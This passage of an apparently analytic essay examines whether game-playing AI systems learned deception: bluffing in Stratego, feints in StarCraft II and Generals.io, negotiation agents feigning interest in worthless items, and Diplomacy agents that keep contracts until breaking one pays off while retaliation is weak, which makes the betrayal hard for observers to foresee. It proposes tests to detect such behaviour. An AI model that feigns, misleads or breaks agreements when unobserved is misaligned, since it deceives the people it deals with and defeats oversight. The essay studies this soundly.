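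DeepNash is no longer available for the test. When Ataraxos's developers proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos's code is public, and its network input also represents a piece's rank separately from what the opponent knows about that rank.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos is the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. Samuel Sokota, Gabriele Farina and four colleagues first described it in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, although Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

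Its training cost less than $8,000 and used about 160 million games of self-play. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* estimates that training DeepNash cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on what one of DeepNash's developers remembered about how long the training took.

Ataraxos trains one network to set up the pieces and another to move them. As in DeepNash, a penalty stops self-play from cycling through the same strategies, but here it pulls the moves towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random, whatever its rank. The penalty is strong at first and weakens during training. This may help with disguise, because the program starts out moving all its pieces alike and has to learn when moving them differently is worth the information it reveals. The developers did not test this idea, but they found that weakening the penalty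 too quickly made play less varied and often easy to exploit.

The network's input also records whether each piece on either side has ever threatened an enemy of a given known rank, fled from one or passed up a chance to attack one. If a fake Spy has declined to attack the 10, the input includes that fact, and the network can learn what it implies without a special rule like DeepNash's.

The evidence about Ataraxos's bluffing comes from the impressions of strong players, who found its pieces harder to read than a human's. They reported that it used some bluffs sparingly and tried others that people consider too risky. Their impressions don't include how often a weak piece imitated a strong one, but someone could count this in the 20 games of AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, a public archive of the series.

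Ataraxos's movements still reveal something about its hidden pieces. Its third network, the belief network, was trained on self-play games to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. When the developers replaced this network's estimates with ones that assume random setups and random moves, Ataraxos's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) fell from 2218 to 2148. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and predictable setups, rather than movements, could explain part of the drop. But the belief network would have had nothing to learn if a self-trained player's setups and movements revealed nothing about its pieces.

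The belief network makes search possible during a game. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, about 40 if it has 25 legal moves. It tries each legal move against each arrangement and plays on to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the estimated values of the resulting positions, shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well, and picks a move at random according to those probabilities. This takes a little over a second.

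For any move Ataraxos makes, developers could save its guesses about the opponent's pieces, a value for every alternative move and about a thousand simulated continuations. If it chased an 8 with a Scout, the continuations might show the simulated opponent bringing a Spy over to attack the Scout, which would be evidence that luring the Spy contributed to the move's value. DeepNash's network, by contrast, produces only move probabilities and a single value for the position.

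The search does not calculate what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's own pieces. Developers could estimate this by running the belief network from the opponent's side of the board, before and after the chase, and checking whether the probability of a 10 went up. That would show what a copy of Ataraxos would infer from the chase, but a human opponent might infer something quite different.

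## Feints in real-time strategy games

In a real-time strategy game, players build armies and fight without taking turns. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units or territory. The rest is hidden by the "fog of war", where an army can move unseen until it comes close to something the opponent owns. Players can therefore hide where their forces are, whereas Stratego players hide what their pieces are. They can also choose which forces to show.

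Feints are useful in real-time strategy games because the fog of war hides much of the map and armies take time to move. A defender who sees troops on the left must decide whether to send help before knowing if those troops will attack. If the help goes left and the main attack comes on the right, the defending troops may not get back in time.

### Two flanks

Suppose an attacker can show a few troops on the left or right flank, then strike either flank. The defender sees the display and commits its whole army to one flank. The strike succeeds only if it hits the undefended flank. The flanks are equally valuable, and the attacker loses nothing by showing troops.

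If the attacker strikes where it showed troops 70 percent of the time, a defender who knows this will always guard that flank, and only 30 percent of strikes will succeed. If the attacker strikes there 40 percent of the time, the defender will guard the other flank, and 40 percent will succeed. In general, if the attacker strikes the displayed flank with probability *m*, a defender who knows *m* can hold the success rate to the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*, so the attacker does best when *m* is one half. This must hold after a display on either flank, since otherwise the defender could exploit the displays for which it doesn't. By the same indifference reasoning as in poker, the defender guards the displayed flank half the time.

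At that point the defender learns nothing from the display. The chance of a strike on the left is one half both before and after troops appear there. Half of the displays are followed by a strike elsewhere, but a defender who knows the attacker's strategy forms no false belief. The attacker gains nothing from the display either, because it could choose where to strike by tossing a coin, show no troops and still succeed half the time.

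A display of troops that sacrifices nothing therefore helps the attacker only if the defender has misjudged the attacker. A defender who always chases visible troops will lose every time to an attacker who always strikes elsewhere. People might keep such a habit for a while, but in self-play the losing copy would tend to drop it.

### When showing troops has a cost

In most real conflicts, troops sent to one place are unavailable elsewhere. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) builds an economic model of this trade-off. In its simplest military version, only one of two locations matters, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker divides its army between them. The defender receives a signal about which location has the larger force, then divides its own army, which is the same size as the attacker's. The attacker's score is its force at the location that matters minus the defender's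 force there.

If the signal is almost perfectly reliable, the attacker must send just over half its army to the wrong place to produce a false signal. In equilibrium, the attacker sometimes does this and sometimes sends its whole army to the real target, while the defender puts three quarters of its army where the signal points. The table shows the attacker's score, as a share of one army, against this defender and against one that ignores the signal and splits its army evenly.

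| Attacker's choice | Defender follows the signal | Defender ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Feint | 1/4 | 0 |

If the defender follows the signal, the attacker's two options score equally, so the attacker is willing to choose either. The troops used for the feint are wasted if the defender ignores the signal.

Unlike the free display, a costly one can carry information in equilibrium. If the defender is risk-averse, preferring to spread its army rather than gamble on one place, the attacker feints less than half the time, so the signal is right more often than not. A feint then exploits a signal the defender has good reason to trust. If the defender cares only about the average result, the signal is again uninformative. Hespanha, in *Application and Value of Deception*, likewise argues that deception can arise between strictly rational players.

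When the defender's information is poor, a small diversion is enough to create doubt, so the attacker always feints a little and keeps most of its army for the real target. Hendricks and McAfee give the 1944 invasion of Normandy as an example. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft, to suggest a landing at Calais. Nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the Normandy landings had begun.

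This explains why a program trained only to win might learn to feint, though it doesn't establish that any particular program does. It also predicts that a feint should lose its value when the opponent can't see it or doesn't react.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game with a large professional scene. Two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gather resources and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game usually lasts about ten minutes. At each step, AlphaStar chooses an action, the units to carry it out, a target and when to observe the game next, which gives it about 10^26 possible choices.

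Random exploration almost never finds a good strategy in a game as large as StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained a neural network to predict the actions of human players in the top 22 percent, using 971,000 recorded games. This imitation alone produced a policy that ranked above 84 percent of human players.

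They then trained the network to win, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy's probabilities. In some games, the network also received a reward for following a building plan taken from a human game.

DeepMind trained its agents in a league that kept old versions as permanent opponents, so that self-play would not cycle through the same strategies. After 44 days the league held almost 900 of these versions. The main agents played half their games against them, mostly against those hardest for them to beat, and about a third against current main agents. DeepMind also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. A main agent that sent its entire army after every diversion would have had an obvious weakness for an exploiter to use.

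The league could therefore have taught AlphaStar both to feint and to resist feints. The imitation stage could also have taught it to feint, because human players feint and a network that predicts their actions may reproduce the movements without any information about their purpose. This makes AlphaStar harder to interpret than Pluribus, which had no human bluffs to copy. Even a clear feint in one of AlphaStar's games would not show whether self-play had discovered the tactic or only preserved it.

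The final version played 30 games with each race on the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. It was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

### What people found when they played it

An earlier version of AlphaStar had won all ten games it played in December 2018 against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa") and Dario Wünsch ("TLO"). Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, and Wünsch normally plays Zerg, as Irpan (2019) notes. Many observers complained that the program had won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right, though he finds the comparison harder to make than it looks.

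Komincz won a follow-up game against an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera around the map as humans do. At one point the prototype chased his flying transport with three units that cannot shoot at flying targets. DeepMind kept the camera for the Grandmaster version and set tighter limits on how fast it could act. Wünsch, a co-author of Vinyals who advised on those limits, found that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". This is some evidence that AlphaStar could fall for diversions.

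AlphaStar's online opponents, like DeepNash's on Gravon, did not know they were playing an AI. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Its feints may fail against opponents who have seen them several times.

### The source of the claim that AlphaStar feints

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to feint, by sending forces to an area as a distraction without intending to attack there. They cite only a 2019 news article by Kelsey Piper for this, probably Vox's report on the January broadcast of the professional matches. pbokelly (2019) quoted the opening of that report the next day in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*. The quoted passage covers the game's difficulty and the score, not feints.

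The article came out in January, nine months before the Grandmaster result, and Vinyals and colleagues describe the program in those matches as a different, preliminary version. Any feint it describes would be evidence about that version only. Park and colleagues nevertheless credit "such advanced deceptive capabilities" with helping AlphaStar defeat 99.8 percent of active players. That percentage refers to the players ranked below AlphaStar, which earned its rating by playing a small number of games, and not to the share of players it defeated.

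Vinyals and colleagues do not describe any feints in their paper. In many experiments, they removed one part of the training and measured how much weaker AlphaStar became, but none of these experiments isolated deception. In DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, Wünsch praised AlphaStar for knowing "exactly when to engage or disengage". A program with that skill will often march towards an enemy and turn back, and some of those retreats will look like feints.

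The claim that AlphaStar feints is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, much weaker than the evidence for bluffing in poker, where a program's cards and bets are both on record. DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's online games with its paper on the system, so anyone making the claim could cite a specific game and the minute when a feint happens, but Park and colleagues cite neither. Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, a press summary of their survey, still lists faking attacks in strategy games among the abilities that AI systems have demonstrated.

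### A superhuman agent for Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler game in which feints would be easier to study. Two players spread over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each has a base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. A player sees only the cells they own and the eight cells around each one. A public scoreboard shows how many troops and cells each side has, but not where the troops are. Both players move simultaneously, every half second.

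In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with 15.35 million parameters to play the game. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The network started with random parameter values, learned without human games and always played against its current self. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Because a random player rarely finds a distant general, training began with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance as the network improved.

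The agent then played on the public ladder for two months in the spring of 2026. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two strongest humans were 189–67 and 32–18, including a few games played after those two months. The longer series leaves no real doubt that the agent was stronger, but the shorter one is weaker evidence (one-sided p = 0.032). Good players still beat the agent fairly often, as it won 70 percent of its games against people rated 100 or more.

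Any feints by this agent must have come from self-play, since it had no human players to imitate. In their description of the game, Straka and colleagues write that "feints toward one flank can mask a real attack elsewhere", and that a player can lead an army through the fog to strike an undefended general from behind. They are describing what the rules make possible. They give no example of the agent feinting and do not measure feints in its play.

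Straka and colleagues looked for signs that the network was tracking something hidden. Most of what they examined had no clear interpretation, but one component usually focused on the area where the enemy general was. After the two sides had met, and before the general was visible, its strongest focus fell within one 3-by-3 block of the correct block on 79 percent of turns, compared with 12 percent for random guessing. This suggests that the network estimates where the enemy general is. But a feinting player needs some sensitivity to what the opponent will conclude from the troops it can see, and they did not look for that.

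### Telling a feint from an abandoned attack

A replay might show an agent's troops approaching the left flank, the defenders following, and the main attack landing on the right. This may be a feint. The agent may equally have started a real attack on the left, then switched to the right because the defenders had left it open. It may also have sent the troops left to scout. The recorded moves and the defender's mistake could be identical in all three cases.

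Researchers could separate them by testing whether the movement persists when the opponent cannot see it. They could take positions in which the agent shows troops on one flank, change the opponent's territory so that the same route lies in fog, and let the agent choose again. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker who sends no signal puts everything into the real target, so a feint should disappear. A scouting trip should persist, and so should a genuine attack, because surprise makes it more attractive. The logic resembles that of the Stratego test in which the opponent already knows a piece's rank.

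The test means little unless the agent can tell that nobody is watching. Its input probably allows this. According to Straka and colleagues, part of the input marks every cell the agent has seen that is in or next to enemy territory, which is roughly the area the opponent can watch.

However, changing the territory so that the defender has fewer cells near the route may also weaken the defender there, which could make the agent switch from a feint to a real attack. The comparison would need many positions, with the number of nearby enemy troops held constant.

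The other test checks whether the value of the movement depends on the opponent's response. Researchers hold the agent's moves fixed for a while and vary the defender's behaviour. The defender plays normally in one set of reruns, while in another researchers delete the approaching troops from its input, so that it plays as if they weren't there. An attack should do better when the defender ignores it, and a feint should do worse. In the table above, the all-out attack rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and the feint falls from 1/4 to 0. An abandoned attack would count as an attack, since it would have gone ahead if nobody had come to stop it.

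The agent's moves should be fixed because an agent that can adapt may meet no resistance on the left, turn its diversion into a real attack and win anyway, which would hide that the troops had gone there as bait. For the same reason, the fixed moves should include the later attack on the right. Researchers could then measure how much worse that attack does when the defenders stay on the right, and compare its results with those of sending all the troops to the right from the start.

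Some movements will probably fall between a feint and an attack. Troops sent to the left can win there if the defenders stay away, or help the attack on the right if the defenders come to meet them. Human commanders do this too, and it seems wrong to insist that such a move is only one or the other. The reruns would at least measure what share of the move's value depends on drawing defenders away. If that share is large, the move comes close to meeting the causal definition's condition on intention, which is that the agent would have no reason to send the troops if the defenders were certain to go left anyway.

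Even then, the tests would show only that the agent moves troops to draw a response. To call this deception, researchers would also need evidence that the defender forms a false belief. In Generals.io, they could have a copy of the agent defend and compare how it divides its troops with and without the display. They could then check whether the display draws troops away from the real target on average, or only in the games where the attack happens to come from the other side. In the symmetric two-flank game, the average effect would be zero.

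Straka and colleagues have released their training code, their simulator and the replays of the agent's rated games. The simulator reproduced 10,000 ranked games exactly, so researchers could restart play from real positions. They would have to choose those positions by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every case where the opponent sees a large group of troops and the main attack then lands far away. AlphaStar's replays could supply similar positions. But DeepMind published only pseudocode for AlphaStar's training, and without the trained network nobody can test what AlphaStar would have done if its opponent had been looking elsewhere.

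## Bargaining agents that feign interest or break agreements

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes programs that a team at Facebook trained to negotiate in English. Some of the programs began by asking for items that were worth nothing to them. In each negotiation, two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and try to agree on how to divide them. Each has a private list of what the items are worth. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but a hat might be worth 5 points to one and nothing to the other. If they fail to agree, or report different deals at the end, both score zero.

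Like CICERO, these agents write only to the other player. Their training and play worked as follows:

1. Lewis and colleagues paid people to hold 5,808 of these negotiations online and trained a neural network to predict what a person would write next.
2. One copy of the network then practised against a second copy. If it scored above its running average, training made the words it had written more likely. If it scored below, training made them less likely.
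3. Before sending a message, the most advanced version generated ten candidates and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each. It sent the candidate with the highest average score.

In the second step only one copy learned. When both did, their language drifted away from English.

### Asking for worthless items

Lewis and colleagues give one example of feigned interest. The two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It offered the human the ball and asked for the hats and books. The human refused, claiming to have no use for the ball, although it was worth 2 points to them. The agent then asked for just the hats, and the human accepted. The agent scored 10 and the human 6. If they had split the hats and the human had kept the rest, the human would have scored 8 and the agent 5.

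How often this happened is unknown. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases", but they give no count and don't say how many conversations they checked. In another conversation they print, the same type of agent did the opposite, offering the human three balls that were worthless to it in its first message.

"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" reports in its introduction that its agents feigned interest in items and later conceded them. It presents this as a sign of sophisticated negotiation and says the agents had "learnt to deceive" without human design. Park and colleagues later wrote that the researchers "admitted" this, which makes them sound more reluctant than they were. Park and colleagues also call the feigned interest the agent's "deceptive plan", although nobody has published evidence that the agent had planned the later concession when it made the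 first request.

Training might favour such requests. An agent that gets both hats scores 10 whether or not it also gets the books, so asking for the books and later giving them up can't lower its score in any deal the partner accepts. The request affects the score only by changing how the partner responds. If the partner is more likely to accept an offer that looks like a concession, practice and simulation will both favour asking for too much at first.

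The request, like the free display of troops in the two-flank game, helps only against an opponent who misjudges it. The practice partner was frozen, so it could never learn to distrust the request.

The agents also sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated the people they bargained with. The habit probably had the same cause as the previous one. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such phrases usually came at the end of the human conversations, when the partner rarely kept bargaining, so the agents' simulations predicted that the new offer would succeed.

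It is less clear that the agents discovered feigned interest on their own. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the research, states that the researchers did not program the behaviour and that the bot discovered it. But it also calls the behaviour a tactic "that people use regularly". If so, some of the people in the 5,808 negotiations may have used it, and the first network could have copied them. Lewis and colleagues thought that those people were generally honest, which would make deceptive messages unlikely from a network trained only to imitate them. Still, the look-ahead step can choose only among ten messages that the network produces, so the network must already have been producing such messages at least occasionally.

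Because the dataset and code are public, researchers could test whether the agents learned this tactic by pursuing points. They could count how often people asked for a worthless item and later gave it up, then compare the rates for the imitating network and the trained agents on the same lists of items. A much higher rate after training would support the claim.

There is also no good evidence that the tactic worked on people. The table shows average scores out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

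| Agent | Score against the imitating network | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements did far better against the network it had trained with, but no better against people than the agent that only imitated them. The deals it reached with people were good, worth 8.0 points on average, but people often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. Lewis and colleagues did not measure how much feigned interest contributed to any of these scores.

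Lewis and colleagues note that deceit requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs. Their agents had no separate component for this. The simulations predicted what the partner would write but did not estimate what the partner thought the books were worth to the agent. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception learned by trial and error from "model-based" deception, in which an agent learns to target how others draw inferences. The 2017 agents fit the trial-and-error description better.

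In a later experiment, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the partner's beliefs. They gave the same bargaining task and three others to eight language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They used another language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before and after each conversation, and calculated how much further from the truth those beliefs had moved. By this measure, the bargaining task produced the least deception of the four. Yet a judge model marked about 40 percent of the messages in it as deceptive, more than in any other task. Lewis and colleagues did not count misleading requests, but even with such a count we could not work out how many partners were misled.

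### The rules of Diplomacy

The Facebook agents could not break a deal because the game ended as soon as both sides reported the same one. In Diplomacy, players make and break agreements throughout the game.

In *Diplomacy*, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), 34 provinces on the map are supply centres. The number a player controls determines how many armies and fleets they can have, and a player who controls 18 wins.

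All units have the same strength, and a province can hold only one. To defeat another unit, an attacker therefore needs support from a nearby unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) give an example in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*. A Red army in Burgundy and a Blue army in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a second Red army, in Picardy, supports the one from Burgundy, Red takes Paris. Units can also support those of other players, so an ally's help can decide a battle.

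Before each turn, players talk privately, mostly in pairs, and can say anything they like, according to *Introduction to Diplomacy*. They don't have to keep any agreement, even a written one, when they write their secret orders.

The rulebook includes an example of a lie. Russia tells Germany that it will move its army out of Prussia, but orders the army to stay. Germany, expecting Prussia to be empty, orders its army in Berlin to Prussia and its fleet in Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army blocks the German army, which blocks the fleet. Germany can't respond until the next turn because it learns of the lie only when everyone reveals their orders.

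Players need help to survive, but only one can win outright. An alliance that helps both sides early on may therefore reach a point where one gains more by attacking the other.

### Contracts instead of sentences

DeepMind's 2022 Diplomacy agents negotiate through formal contracts instead of sentences, so there is no wording to misinterpret. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) defines these contracts in terms of actions, where an action is a complete set of orders for one player's units. If *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ are the actions available to players *i* and *j* in the coming turn, a contract is a pair (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ is a subset of *A*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ is a subset of *A*ⱼ. Each player promises to choose an action from its own subset, and breaks the contract by choosing one outside it.

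For example, Red might promise that its unit in Ruhr will not enter Burgundy and that its unit in Piedmont will move to Marseilles. In return, Green promises to move a unit from Brest to Gascony. Red can still do as it likes with its other units. The contract covers only the next turn.

Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of reaching agreements. In the first, the only contract available is peace. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it. In the second, a contract specifies every order the two players will give. Each player can accept only one contract per turn, so an offer has to be more attractive than other players' offers.

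The agents started with a policy and a value function from an earlier program that played without communication. That program had learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. To evaluate a peace contract, an agent samples possible next turns with and without the contract. When it samples turns with the contract, it removes the forbidden actions from both players' policies. It then compares the average values of the resulting positions and proposes peace if the contract improves its own prospects.

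The agent scores each detailed contract by multiplying the two players' expected gains over having no deal. If one contract would raise the agent's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and its partner's by 1, and another would raise them by 4 and 3, the agent prefers the second because its product is 12 rather than 8. The partner is also more likely to accept the second contract.

Kramár and colleagues call agents that always keep their contracts Baseline Negotiators. With detailed contracts, these agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that used the same networks but could not negotiate. With peace contracts, they won up to 56 percent more often.

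### Three deviators

Kramár and colleagues then built agents that can break contracts. These deviators negotiate exactly as Baseline Negotiators do but choose their orders differently afterwards.

The Simple Deviator ignores its contracts when choosing orders and picks whatever looks best under its ordinary policy. It assumes nothing about whether its partners will keep the contracts. It sometimes keeps a contract itself because the contract happens to allow the orders it prefers.

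The Conditional Deviator makes use of its partner's promise:

1. It samples possible actions from its full policy, including ones the contract forbids.
2. It simulates the next turn for each action, assuming that the partner keeps the contract, and finds the action with the highest average value.
3. It does the same for a sample of actions that the contract allows.
4. If the best action from the full policy has a higher value than the best allowed action, it breaks the contract, however small the gain.

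The Learned Deviator behaves exactly like a Baseline Negotiator until two conditions hold in the same turn, and from then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The immediate gain from breaking the contract (the difference between the two values in step 4) must exceed one threshold, and the other players' power to retaliate must be below another.

The measure of retaliation is calculated from the position expected after the break. It is the smaller of two numbers: the strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of all players other than that partner and the deviator. If the deviator would have a 60 percent chance, its strongest partner 10 percent and everyone else 30 percent, the measure is 10 percent. If the partner instead had 35 percent and everyone else 5 percent, it would be 5 percent. Kramár and colleagues reason that a partner so far ahead of the remaining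 players would already have good reason to fight the deviator, so provoking it would do the deviator little harm.

The Learned Deviator's designers wrote its rule for breaking contracts and chose the two quantities the rule depends on. They optimised only the rule's two thresholds, using a grid search. They tried many pairs of values against six opponents that punish broken contracts, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and looked for the pair with which the agent won most often. The policy and value networks stayed fixed throughout. Self-play produced the bluffs in poker, but here the designers built in the ability to break promises and used the search only to find when breaking them helps the agent win.

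The deviators never sign a contract in order to break it, even though Conditional Deviators break contracts routinely. When a deviator evaluates a contract, it calculates what the contract would be worth if both sides kept it. It considers breaking the contract only after signing.

The Conditional Deviator therefore meets the functional definition of deception but not the causal one. Its partner chooses orders as though the deviator will keep the contract, which counts as a false belief under the causal definition when the deviator is about to break it. But the deviator did not sign in order to produce that belief, so it does not meet the condition on intention. It fits the functional definition well because its broken contracts form a regular pattern, leave partners with false expectations and help it win.

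### Punishing broken contracts

Both the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won up to about three times as often as they did. The Baseline Negotiators were easy to exploit because they treat every contract as certain to hold, even with a player that has already broken many.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of defence. Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with a player that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make that player lose. They score each possible action as their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. If one action gives a Sanctioning Agent a 20 percent chance and the deviator 30 percent, and another gives them 17 and 20 percent, the agent chooses the second, giving up 3 percentage points to lower the deviator's chance by 10. Both kinds of agent keep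 responding this way until the game ends, and neither breaks contracts itself.

Refusing further contracts considerably reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and removed it in some mixes of players. Sanctioning worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won much less often than they did. But punishing others sets an agent back when many players break contracts, and the agent might do better by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so further training could gradually erode the cooperation.

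The Learned Deviator tested whether a more patient program could get around the sanctions. The table shows its results with the best thresholds when it played alone against six Sanctioning Agents.

| | Peace contracts | Detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
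| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator's 1.7 percent advantage is tiny. If every game has a single winner, it wins about 145 games in 1,000, compared with about 143 for each of seven equal players. Over 40,000 games, a win rate of this size has a standard error of nearly 2 games per 1,000, about as large as the gain. Picking the best of many threshold pairs also tends to favour pairs that did well by luck. Unless the final figures come from many more than 40,000 games, the true advantage could be zero.

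The win rate of 53.1 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much breaking contracts helps. The Learned Deviator breaks contracts when it has a lot to gain and its partners are weak, so it was probably already ahead in many of those games. Kramár and colleagues say only that such games are few. If they made up one game in twenty, a gain of 2 wins per 1,000 games overall would mean that breaking contracts raised the agent's chance of winning those games by about 4 percentage points, from 49 to 53 percent.

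Kramár and colleagues find it striking that human players also tend to keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the rules of Diplomacy reward this strategy for humans and AI alike. The sanctions also favor late betrayal because they last until the end of the game. A player that breaks a contract on turn 82 of 101 faces about 19 turns of punishment, compared with about 90 for a player that breaks one on turn 10.

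### What an observer sees before the break

In a typical game in which it breaks a contract, the Learned Deviator first keeps every contract for about 80 turns. Its orders give no warning of the break, because until the two conditions hold, it runs the same procedure as a Baseline Negotiator, which never breaks a contract. It doesn't move units into position a few turns early or become evasive in conversation, as a human planning a betrayal might.

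A longer record helps little. Suppose a Learned Deviator breaks a contract in one game in twenty, and an observer starts out thinking a player is equally likely to be a Learned Deviator or a Baseline Negotiator. After one complete game without a broken contract, the probability that the player is a Learned Deviator falls from 50 percent to about 49. It would take 58 such games in a row to bring that probability below 5 percent.

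An observer could learn more by working out when breaking an agreement would benefit the agent. DeepMind has released the policy and value networks, so anyone who can see the board and the contracts could estimate the gain from breaking each contract and the other players' ability to retaliate. These estimates would identify the dangerous turns, but they would be the same for a Baseline Negotiator in the same position. To tell which kind of player it is, the observer would need to see the program itself, with its rule and two thresholds.

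*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to detect deception between human Diplomacy players. The method extracts the proposed agreement from a conversation, estimates its value using agents' value functions, and combines this estimate with features of the text. Most messages it flags as deceptive are deceptive, whereas a language model used for comparison wrongly flagged many truthful messages. People may reveal their deception through the offers they make, but the Learned Deviator would be harder to detect this way because it proposes the same contracts as an honest agent.

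Researchers who could run the agent could test it without waiting for turn 82, because the two conditions depend on the position and the contract, not on how long the game has lasted. They could set up a position where the partners are weak and breaking a contract would bring a large gain, let the agent sign a contract, and look at its orders. A Learned Deviator would immediately start looking for the action that benefits it most, while a Baseline Negotiator would keep its promise. The test would work because the Learned Deviator's rule does not distinguish a staged position from a real game.

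## How Meta built CICERO to be honest in Diplomacy

The Learned Deviator breaks contracts because its designers wrote a rule for breaking them. Meta gave CICERO no such rule and tried to make it honest, largely because its team thought honesty would help it win games. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked on the program, said in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie". According to Goff, this was true even when it told players that it was attacking them, because they could then believe its promises not to attack.

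CICERO's honesty came from the way Meta connected its move planning to its language model. Goff describes the honesty as something CICERO learned, but nothing in its training rewarded true messages. Self-play improved its choice of moves without any dialogue, and its language model learned by imitating people, who sometimes lie.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose CICERO is playing France and talking to England. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a loop that runs many times in a single turn:

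1. **Predict.** A model trained to imitate human players takes in the board and CICERO's conversations. It gives a probability for each set of orders a player might submit, and CICERO keeps 35 likely sets for each player.
2. **Adjust.** A planner shifts these predictions towards orders that are good for the player giving them. It pairs CICERO with one other player at a time because conversations are private, and England can't react to a deal it hasn't heard about.
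3. **Choose.** The planner samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and picks the set of orders for France that does best against them on average, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation.
4. **Form the CICERO intent.** To its own orders, CICERO adds a set for England. It considers only orders that England is fairly likely to give and that a person might plausibly suggest at this point, and picks the set that helps France most.
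5. **Write.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters generates candidate messages from the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
6. **Filter.** Several checks remove candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt France's position.
7. **Repeat.** CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it submits the latest plan.

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, CICERO plays France and has just asked England to stop fighting. If England agrees, the planner estimates an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and CICERO withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO attacks Edinburgh instead. If England agrees on condition that France also gives up Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in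 place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

CICERO plans again after every message, which allows it to cooperate with other players. The supplement to the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues compares the orders CICERO submitted in its league games with those it would have given before each turn's talks. With the talks, 2.6 support moves per game matched what the supported unit actually did, up from 2.1 without them. The human players made 3.5 such moves per game.

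### The penalty for unusual play

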